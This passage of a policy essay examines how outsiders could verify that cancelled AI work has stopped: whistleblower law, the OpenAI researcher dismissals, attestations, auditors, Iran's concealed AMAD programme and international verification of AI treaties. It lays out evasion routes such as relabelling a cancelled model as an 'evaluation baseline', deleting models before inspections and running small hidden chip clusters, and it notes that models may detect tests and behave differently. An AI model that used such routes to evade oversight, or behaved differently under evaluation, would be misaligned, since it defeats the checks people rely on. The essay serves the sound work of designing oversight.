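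Grassley's bill has made little progress. In June, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). The Senate's July vote on starting debate on the defence bill, 50 to 46, fell short of the number needed to proceed (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November (Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026).

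Bills lapse if Congress has not passed them by early January, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. Grassley is a Republican, but his bill has sponsors from both parties, so it could still pass if reintroduced.

A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, could make it much easier to report violations of some stop orders. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development when there is an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). If Congress passed both bills, an employee who reported work that continued despite such an order would be reporting a violation of federal law. The House plans might also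 weaken existing protection. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that they would replace state laws on frontier safety, including California's, with federal rules.

### What retaliation costs, and what a report could earn

Under SB 53, an employee who sues must show that a protected report probably contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. The court can also award legal fees and order a temporary halt to the retaliation, according to the text of the law on FindLaw. These remedies matter more than the state's fine for retaliation, which LawAI puts at no more than $10,000.

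An employee may have far more than that at stake. Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

Paying for reports can offset such a risk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects with their help. Scher reports that the SEC has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, and that people can report anonymously. This shows that a government can run such a scheme on a large scale, though we can't tell from the total how many frauds the SEC would have found anyway.

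The scheme would be hard to copy for stop orders because the penalties may be too small for a share to be worth much. SB 53's highest fine is $1 million per violation, so the same percentages would yield $100,000 to $300,000, a fraction of what Kokotajlo could have lost. Grassley's bill offers no reward, but would give a worker who won a retaliation case their job back and twice their lost pay. A company could offer a fixed reward for reports that its auditor confirms. This would also avoid tempting anyone to delay a report while the breach and their share of the penalty grow. An employee of a listed developer might already qualify for an SEC reward if the company deceived investors about stopping a project.

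### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it accused of giving confidential information to an outside safety organisation. The three were Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. In its first statement, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". None of them had reported a broken stop order, but the dismissals may affect whether colleagues would report one.

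KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) set out both accounts. Balesni said a company representative told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing OpenAI's intellectual property. Korbak had been the technical contact for an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, run by METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI risks) and Redwood Research (another safety group). Korbak reported being dismissed over communications with METR, without details or anything in writing. Wang said she was told the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove that access.

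OpenAI replied that all three had broken clear policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo the company released, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". The leader also strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included continuing to work with outside evaluators.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Most OpenAI employees probably can't tell either, so they have to decide whether to speak based on what they have heard. In an open letter, the researchers worried that the company's statements had left former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. The researchers may be right, but they are parties to the dispute, and nobody has published figures on staff reports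 before and after October. OpenAI's directors could check, because SB 53 requires large developers to share reports from their internal channel with directors every quarter.

Another problem is that SB 53 does not list METR as a recipient of protected reports. An employee who suspected a breach might prefer to ask METR, because it understands training logs better than most prosecutors do, but could not count on that law for protection.

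Staff may also report a problem without anyone acting on it. On 29 October twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman about the dismissals. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports their claim, based on The New York Times, that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time. If so, the people with the power to act on the warning also had a launch date to meet.

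A company that needs to dismiss someone who has raised concerns can limit the damage by first asking a person outside that employee's chain of command to review the evidence, and by giving the reasons for the dismissal in writing. Colleagues will then know that someone independent has seen the evidence, even if they don't see it themselves.

### Schlesinger's order

Leaders can also ask staff directly instead of waiting for reports. In May 1973 CIA director James Schlesinger learned from the press that the agency had helped a former officer who took part in a burglary for the White House. He ordered all employees to tell him about any activity, past or present, that might fall outside the agency's legal charter. He invited former employees to do the same, and told people to telephone his office so they could bypass their managers.

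The replies filled 693 pages, which became known as the "family jewels". They described wiretaps on journalists, the opening of private mail, the infiltration of protest groups and the long confinement of a Soviet defector. The CIA published most of the collection in 2007. Scher cites the order as a precedent for leaders who want to show that compliance is a priority. The order also produced much information that a new director would have struggled to find in the files.

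Even so, the shellfish toxin stayed in its storeroom for almost two more years. Schlesinger had asked about activities outside the charter, and staff may not have thought this covered two unused cans. His successor, William Colby, repeated the request several times before an officer mentioned Fort Detrick in 1975. A leader looking for a specific cancelled project should therefore name it, ask about leftover materials as well as work, and ask more than once.

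### Signed statements

An attestation is a signed statement by a named person that certain work is not taking place. Scher suggests that AI developers could periodically submit attestations from at least five employees in different divisions. The nearest legal model is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron. The act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to personally certify its financial reports every quarter, with criminal penalties for false statements.

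Criminal law does not enforce a company's own stop order, but the company can make signing a false statement grounds for dismissal. People who have signed also can't claim that they didn't know about the order. The wording of the statement matters a great deal. Nathan Gordon, the CIA chemist, argued that the president's order did not apply to his agency, so he could sincerely have signed a statement that he had complied with it, but not one that his storeroom held no shellfish toxin.

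For Lantern, the statement might read: "Since 1 April 2027 I have not trained, tested, run or changed Lantern or anything derived from it. I hold no copy of its weights, code, data or scores. I know of nobody who has done any of this or holds any such copy, except as I have written below." The last clause lets an honest person report a copy on a forgotten laptop and still sign.

The choice of signatories matters even more. Suppose 5 per cent of a company's staff know about a hidden project, and 80 per cent of those would refuse to sign a false statement. Each randomly chosen employee then has a 4 per cent chance of exposing the project by refusing to sign. By the same formula as for job reviews, the chance that at least one of five randomly chosen employees refuses is about 18 per cent.

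If the auditor picks five people whose jobs would bring them close to the work, such as the scheduler's operator and the storage administrator, and each has a 50 per cent chance of knowing about it, the result rises to 92 per cent. If the person hiding the project picks the five, the result may be zero. The formula also assumes that the signatories decide independently, which they won't if one manager pressures them all.

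Scher considers signed statements easy to introduce but ineffective against a highly competent adversary. People who have hidden a training run will probably sign a false statement too. Signed statements are more useful for finding honest mistakes, such as the invented retailer's forgotten Sunday job, and for giving a nervous employee a reason to speak up.

### Auditors and resident inspectors

An auditor can check what staff tell her against the records, and use it to decide which records to search. If an employee reports that a cancelled model is running under the label "evaluation baseline", she can search for that label instead of relying on a random sample to include it.

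She must also be independent of the people she checks. If the chief executive can cut her budget or dismiss her, she can investigate a project team but not the chief executive. The board should therefore control her budget and any decision to dismiss her, and should receive her reports directly. SB 53 has a similar safeguard for its anonymous reporting channel. When a company shares reports with its officers and directors, it must exclude anyone a report accuses. It must also send the person who made the report a monthly update. OpenAI and other large developers covered by SB 53 should therefore already have such a channel, but it doesn't replace an audit team that actively looks for problems.

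Even an auditor who answers to the board works for the company. Inspectors at US nuclear power plants are more independent because they work for the regulator, so the plants' managers cannot dismiss them. Since 1978 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time resident inspectors at every plant to watch daily operations. Scher proposes similar full-time auditors for AI developers under an international agreement. They would spend more time reading code, job records and internal messages than walking around, and would need permission to see this material.

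In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would put evaluators inside frontier laboratories and let the government block risky training. An evaluator already working on site could check fairly quickly whether a blocked run had ended. The FRONTIER Act would instead have the government license independent organisations to assess developers.

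Developers have publicly described more limited arrangements so far. OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine internal records about the Hugging Face break-in, but the two groups called the investigation "brief" in their report. On 12 September Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. The dismissed researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, and the company says it remains committed to bringing in evaluators. Press accounts of these plans mention no duty to check that cancelled work has stopped. The House Democrats also asked OpenAI to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place.

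### Surveillance, caution and false accusations

Watching staff more closely can reveal more hidden work, but it can also do more harm. Scher's list of checks includes installing monitoring software on work devices and requiring researchers to work in secure offices without their phones. Governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher regards whistleblowing as one of the least invasive methods, with little risk of misuse.

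Monitoring may also discourage the people an auditor relies on. According to the House Democrats' letter, OpenAI reportedly checked the dismissed researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages in their chats with a researcher then at Redwood. An employee who expects such a search may avoid talking to outsiders even when company policy allows it. It is better to monitor the cancelled project's files and computing jobs, which belong to the organisation, than everything its former staff write.

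Strict checks may also discourage useful research. The engineers at Neptune who spent more time on unofficial projects tended to earn better ratings. Fewer people will try an odd idea if every experiment needs an explanation. A company can reduce this effect by applying strict checks only to projects it stopped for safety or legal reasons.

A broad search produces many false accusations, as lie detector screening shows. The CIA and NSA require polygraph tests for all their personnel, but scientists have not established that these work reliably for screening. Suppose a company tests 1,000 people, five of whom know about a hidden project, with a test that catches 80 per cent of liars and wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest people. The test will flag four of the five along with about 100 innocent colleagues, so fewer than 4 per cent of the people flagged will know about the project.

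Reports from colleagues can be wrong too. A colleague may mistake wind-down work for development, not know about an exemption, or dislike the person they name. SB 53 lets a covered employee use the anonymous channel in good faith, but protects them from retaliation only if they had reasonable cause to believe what they reported. LawAI points out that an honest employee with weak evidence could use the channel properly and still have no claim under that section if their name leaked. An employer can close this gap by promising not to punish anyone for a report made in good faith, even a mistaken one.

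The person under suspicion also needs protection. The auditor should check the project's exemptions and job records before she names the person to anyone, and then ask the person for an explanation. If the explanation is sound, she should say so in writing to everyone who knew about the inquiry.

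## Checking from outside when the leadership itself may be hiding the work

An auditor who answers to the board can investigate anyone below it. If the board wants the work to continue, she has nobody to report it to. The directors can write a stop order that covers only the visible part of the project, enforce it strictly, and pay for the rest through an office she has no right to enter. The staff she interviews may truthfully say the work has stopped, because they know only about the part that did.

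When an organisation's leaders may be hiding the work, someone outside it has to check, such as a regulator, a foreign government or an international inspectorate. One of the fullest records of outsiders trying to do this concerns AMAD, Iran's secret programme to build nuclear weapons, which senior officials ordered to stop in late 2003.

### AMAD's official end

*The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019) describes AMAD as a top-down programme with a budget and an approved plan to build five nuclear weapons and carry out an underground test. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh ran the programme. The paper's main source is a collection of Iranian files that Israel unveiled in 2018.

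By mid-2003 Iran's leaders had reason to fear exposure. American troops had just taken Baghdad. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries use nuclear material peacefully, had found particles of highly enriched uranium at several Iranian sites. Iran had told them that its home-built centrifuges had never held nuclear material.

*Breaking Up and Reorienting Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program*, by Albright, Heinonen and Stricker, reconstructs what happened next from the Israeli files. The defence minister issued new instructions, and the technical committee of Project 110, the part of AMAD that developed the warhead, met eight times in August and September 2003 to carry them out. It had to decide which work could continue openly and which had to be secret.

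The committee considered whether each activity had an innocent explanation. According to the minutes, a Dr Majid defined open activities as "those that could be explained as part of something else". A Dr Masoud wanted to conceal the neutron research because "we have no explanation" for it. The planners also asked whether the work would leave radioactive traces. They put the contaminating work last and wanted it portable so that staff could move it before inspectors or spies arrived.

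The planners meant to move the open work to universities. Two new centres, one for applied physics and one for shock and explosion technology, would have no administrative link to Project 110, but the project's head would have a say in who supervised them. An auditor at the university would have found physicists doing genuine research. Mohammad-Mehdi Hadavi, a defence ministry official, told the committee that the number of people in the two parts "will not decrease".

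On 21 October Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend uranium enrichment. It had promised the IAEA a few days earlier to fully disclose its past and present nuclear activities. On 25 October Fakhrizadeh wrote that the general aim was "to announce the closure of Project Amad", while "special activities" continued under the title of scientific development. He probably meant an announcement inside Iran, because the government was still telling the IAEA in 2015 that AMAD had never existed.

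This makes the work after 2003 a covert project. The leadership that ordered the halt had also planned what would continue, so nobody in Tehran was defying the halt. The leadership deceived the inspectors, to whom it had promised full disclosure.

Between late 2003 and mid-2004, Iran also demolished about half a dozen buildings at a site in Tehran where the weapons work had begun, and scraped the ground. It let inspectors in afterwards but would not let them sample the rubble. It later built a sports complex there.

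Fakhrizadeh stayed in charge as the organisation changed its name. By 2011 he was leading the Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research, known by its Persian initials, SPND. One of the Israeli files lists several other known or suspected AMAD officials among SPND's leaders, including Hadavi. A planning document on neutron research, reportedly from 2007, recommended hiring people who had done the relevant calculations before. Tracing staff is more useful than tracing project titles, but finding the same people together doesn't prove that the work continued, since weapons physicists need new jobs after a programme closes.

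### What outsiders concluded

Governments and inspectors reached different conclusions about the years after 2003. Albright and colleagues quote the American and IAEA assessments in this table.

| Assessment | Conclusion about work after 2003 |
|---|---|
| US National Intelligence Estimate, 2007 | Iran halted its weapons programme in autumn 2003 (high confidence) and had not restarted it by mid-2007 (moderate confidence) |
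| IAEA, 2011 | A structured programme existed before the end of 2003, some relevant activities continued, and some might still be going on |
| IAEA, 2015 | Some work continued after 2004, but the agency had found no sign of any after 2009 |
| Albright and colleagues, 2018 | The programme continued in a smaller, dispersed form, and no evidence shows that Iran ever fully halted it |
| Arnold and colleagues, 2019 | The order ended the full-scale programme, but leaders chose to continue research on remaining technical gaps |

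Part of the disagreement is about what "halted" means. The American estimate was right that the full-scale effort to build weapons stopped but, if the files are genuine, wrong to treat this as the end of weapons work. Britain, France, Germany and Israel believed at the time that work continued on a reduced scale, which fits the files better.

The files also suggest that the IAEA underestimated Iran's programme, even after twelve years of inspections and with help from national intelligence agencies. In 2015 the IAEA judged that Iran had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some relevant skills. Arnold and colleagues think this was wrong, because the files appear to show that Iran had finished a weapon design by 2003 and was preparing to manufacture it, though it had hardly any centrifuges running to enrich the uranium.

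The reliability of the files is disputed. Israel says it took about 55,000 pages and another 55,000 computer files, roughly a fifth of the archive. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu unveiled them in a speech attacking the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, so Israel had an interest in how people interpreted them. Iran says the files are not authentic and called it "laughably absurd" that it would leave such secrets in a warehouse.

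Albright and colleagues had a professional translator check Israel's translations. But Israel did not give them the Persian original of the committee's minutes, so Israel's version is the only source for the remarks by Majid, Masoud and Hadavi. Arnold and colleagues went to Israel for a briefing in January 2019 without a Persian speaker or an expert in authentication. They could not tell whether the archive also held evidence in Iran's favour, but they still found it convincing because the documents were so detailed and fitted the public record so well.

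The evidence that Iran planned to continue is fairly strong. One planning document directs the secret part of the work towards completing "the existing timetable of building nuclear weapons". There is less evidence of what Iran did, and the archive largely ends in the mid-2000s. It is debatable whether research that fills gaps in a finished design, with no factory and almost no uranium, counts as a weapons programme. Albright and colleagues put the burden on Iran to prove that it stopped, but a lack of evidence for a full halt does not show that the work continued until 2018.

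### Twenty-eight ways to check AI research

Iran's planners worried about contamination because inspectors can detect tiny particles of uranium. AI research leaves no such residue, and Scher points out that its only conspicuous physical traces are chips and data centres. His paper lists 28 methods for checking that countries obey an international ban on certain AI research.

| Purpose | Methods | Examples |
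|---|---|---|
| Finding covert projects | 8 | Intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
| Monitoring organisations that have declared themselves | 12 | AI review of code, registration of research plans, tests of finished models |
| Checking what declared chips are doing | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods, monitoring of prompts and answers |
| Keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading | 3 | Better security for algorithms and data |

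Scher does not count five of the 28 methods, including teaching researchers the rules, as verification in the usual sense. He ranks the methods within each group by an informal judgement of their benefits and drawbacks. He guesses that criminalising the research would reduce the effort put into it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. Those who continued would presumably be the most determined researchers.

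Most of these methods need an institution to run them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that would create one. It defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would oversee a technical body that sets detailed limits. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a declared facility.

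The draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models. This works rather like a successor clause, because it stops a country from continuing to train an old frontier model on the grounds that it isn't training a new one. But at the speeds the draft assumes, 16 H100s could perform 10²³ FLOP in 73 days, and a group that small would escape monitoring. The treaty is only a proposal, and its authors acknowledged that governments did not yet have the political will to adopt it.

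### Spies and interviews

Intelligence agencies can watch organisations they already suspect by intercepting communications, recruiting people close to the work, and looking for payments for chips or new staff. These methods are ready to use and do not need the suspect's cooperation. If a government moved a cancelled model to a military laboratory, an agency might notice the transfers of people or equipment. A project that nobody suspects is harder to find, especially if it is small.

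Intelligence agencies can still miss a great deal. Foreign services had penetrated Iran's programme extensively, and Arnold and colleagues list it as an open question why they did not learn the contents of the archive earlier. An agency that finds something may also be unable to convince others without exposing its sources. Baker and colleagues suggest that countries with weak agencies could rely on a rival of the suspect, for example by trusting the United States to watch China closely and China to watch the United States.

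Interviews can expose a false story when many people have to tell it. In papers on large models, Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors for GPT-4 and 1,254 for Gemini. In a secret effort of that size, many people might contradict one another. A handful of people continuing a cancelled model could agree on a story much more easily, and AI agents reduce the number of people who need to know about the work.

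The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility, which sets a precedent for AI inspections. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by foreign officials. But if that government is suspected of hiding the work, its representative would be in the room while the researcher is questioned. A researcher with something to reveal would be safer speaking abroad, and Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

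The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would also let inspectors track where people who once did restricted research now work. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. Such tracking might have helped in Iran, where an inspector could have asked why warhead specialists had all moved to new university centres. The answer might have been innocent, but she would have known whom to interview.

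### Inspections that need the suspect's consent

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. According to Scher, no country has ever used this power. He proposes a similar power for AI, perhaps with warrants from an international judge whom the host country has accepted in advance.

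The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues is weaker on this point because it would require the Executive Council to approve each inspection by consensus. As long as the council consists of the United States and China, either could block an inspection of its own territory. The procedure would therefore work against a third country but could fail if one of the two leading AI powers was hiding something. Both would keep running their own intelligence operations, which would partly make up for this. Taking away the suspected country's vote would be a simple remedy, but both powers might refuse to sign a treaty that did so.

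Once the council approved an inspection, the host would have 24 hours to open the site, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime. Inspectors should still be able to find a large data centre, since nobody can dismantle thousands of chips and their cooling equipment unnoticed in a day. But the host could easily delete a model in that time, or send a copy elsewhere over a network, so inspectors may find the chips but not what ran on them. The draft also caps inspections at 20 a year in each country, so each false alarm leaves one fewer for real violations.

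### New methods and unexplained improvements

A government with a secret laboratory may still need its large, declared data centres. It can try out an idea on a few hidden chips, but to confirm that the idea works at full scale, or to benefit from it, the government would want to use it in a big training run. Scher proposes that inspectors review the code of every monitored run for methods that were neither published nor declared, since these would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research.

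The treaty draft would turn this into a list of approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve each monitored run in writing, after checking that it used only those techniques. This could catch a team that developed a method in a cancelled project and later put it into a permitted model, but not a team that kept training an old model by familiar methods under a false label, or one that did all its work in a hidden data centre.

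The review also depends on the chips running the same code that inspectors read. Baker and colleagues describe a check in which inspectors rerun randomly chosen segments of the training on computers they trust and see whether they get roughly the declared result. If a cancelled model had been running as an "evaluation baseline", the rerun should produce a different result from the declared one. But a dishonest developer might be able to fake results it never computed, and researchers have not yet solved this problem.

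Inspectors could also test the models. If a treaty has frozen both research and the scale of training, new models should not be getting much better, so a sudden improvement would need an explanation. Scher recommends such tests mainly where inspectors have little other access. Inspectors need the model to test it, so this method cannot detect one that a government keeps secret.

Such a test can prompt an investigation but cannot settle it. Nobody can accurately predict how good a model should be from the resources that went into it, and some models can detect when they are being tested and may behave differently. An old model may also improve because somebody has found a better way to prompt it. The method would be almost useless for checking a single cancelled project while the rest of the industry carried on, because everyone's models would be improving anyway.

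### Declared and undeclared data centres

Baker and colleagues divide the checking of large-scale AI work into four jobs. Inspectors have to confirm that declared work is what its owner says it is, confirm that it obeys the rules, account for the remaining capacity of known data centres, and make sure that nobody has a hidden one. A government that wants to cheat will exploit whichever check is weakest, so an excellent check on declared data centres may push the work into undeclared ones.

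The researchers describe six largely independent ways, which they call layers, to do all four jobs.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of what they run | Current chips are probably hackable, and fixing this could mean replacing millions of them |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
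| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors estimate total computing and rerun samples of the declared work | Small projects can hide in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Staff contradict one another or let something slip | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepts and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

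The last three could start soon, but the first three need years of engineering, and in early 2025 most of the technical problems were receiving little or no attention. Baker and colleagues could outline a plausible answer to every way of cheating they had thought of, but that is weaker evidence than a trial in which skilled opponents try to cheat.

Sensors and taps cannot find an undeclared building, so the researchers suggest tracking chips from manufacture to disposal, with random checks on where they are. They also discuss chips that stop working without regular permission from an inspector, although this would give the inspector the power to shut down a country's data centres.

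Scher and colleagues add satellite images, sales records, interviews with the technicians who build data centres, and a search for sites that use unusual amounts of electricity. They would also inspect aluminium smelters, because these use as much power as a large data centre and could conceal one. Comparing their estimates of how hard the search would be with how fast each site could reach the treaty's limit shows where the difficulty is.

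| H100 chips at the hidden site | Time to perform 10²⁴ FLOP | How hard the site is to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Probably quite difficult |

These times assume fast, low-precision arithmetic. At the more conservative speed used earlier for accounting, a thousand chips would take 29 days to reach the limit. At either speed, a site that inspectors might well miss could exceed the limit within a month. A thousand H100s draw about 0.7 megawatts before cooling, which would not look unusual on a factory's electricity bill.

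New chips are easier to follow, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. The chips already in circulation are the bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for a hundred hidden sites of a thousand chips each.

### Privacy, abuse and feasibility

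Foreign inspectors who can read a company's training code could steal it, but Baker and colleagues argue that inspectors don't need to see it. Both sides could examine a checking program in advance, then run it on a computer that reports only whether the developer passed. Some chips already have features meant for this, but hackers have often broken similar protections, so for now a developer would be taking a real risk. The treaty proposal concedes that verification could leak secrets and that the United States would lose its lead in AI under a halt.

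A government could also misuse the treaty's powers to gather AI chips in monitored buildings and keep track of researchers against its own citizens. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. That gives readers a reason to accept some risk of abuse only if they think superintelligence is coming soon, and it would not protect a researcher whose government uses the tracking list against its critics. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and international control of the system as safeguards.

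Scher proposes that governments sponsor research into lie detection, since even a weak signal could prompt further inquiry. Baker and colleagues agree that it could make interviews more reliable, but don't recommend developing it because it could be abused. Their case is stronger, because a broad screening programme would flag many innocent people. They also limit their scheme to projects that use thousands of chips for months, partly to prevent government overreach, so it would exclude most of the small clusters that the treaty would cover.

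The treaty would also let a member country decide for itself to use sabotage or military strikes if it had "credible evidence" that someone was trying to build superintelligence. Force is meant as a last resort, and the attacker would have to explain its reasons publicly and stop once the threat had ended. The Council would review the action, but a Council member could veto any finding against itself. The dispute over Iran shows how dangerous this could be, because allied governments with good intelligence reached opposite conclusions about whether a weapons programme still existed.

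It may also be impossible to hold back a given level of ability for long. If the computing needed to reach it keeps falling threefold each year, it will fall by a factor of 243 in five years. A model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would then take about 4 × 10²¹, which 16 H100s could perform in three days. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification can hold back such ability indefinitely. They see it as a way to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

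The treaty proposal argues that defences probably won't be enough, since some technologies, such as biological weapons, may favour the attacker. It would also slow the trend by banning the research behind it. But that makes the limits on chips depend on the limits on research, which are harder to check because so much useful research needs only a few chips.

Scher himself is unsure how well countries could verify such a ban. He regards secret data centres as the hardest problem, especially if AI systems can do the research without human experts. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet, and argued for acting before governments built them. Without waiting for a treaty, governments could start recording who buys AI chips. Each year without these records adds to the chips that inspectors would later have to trace.
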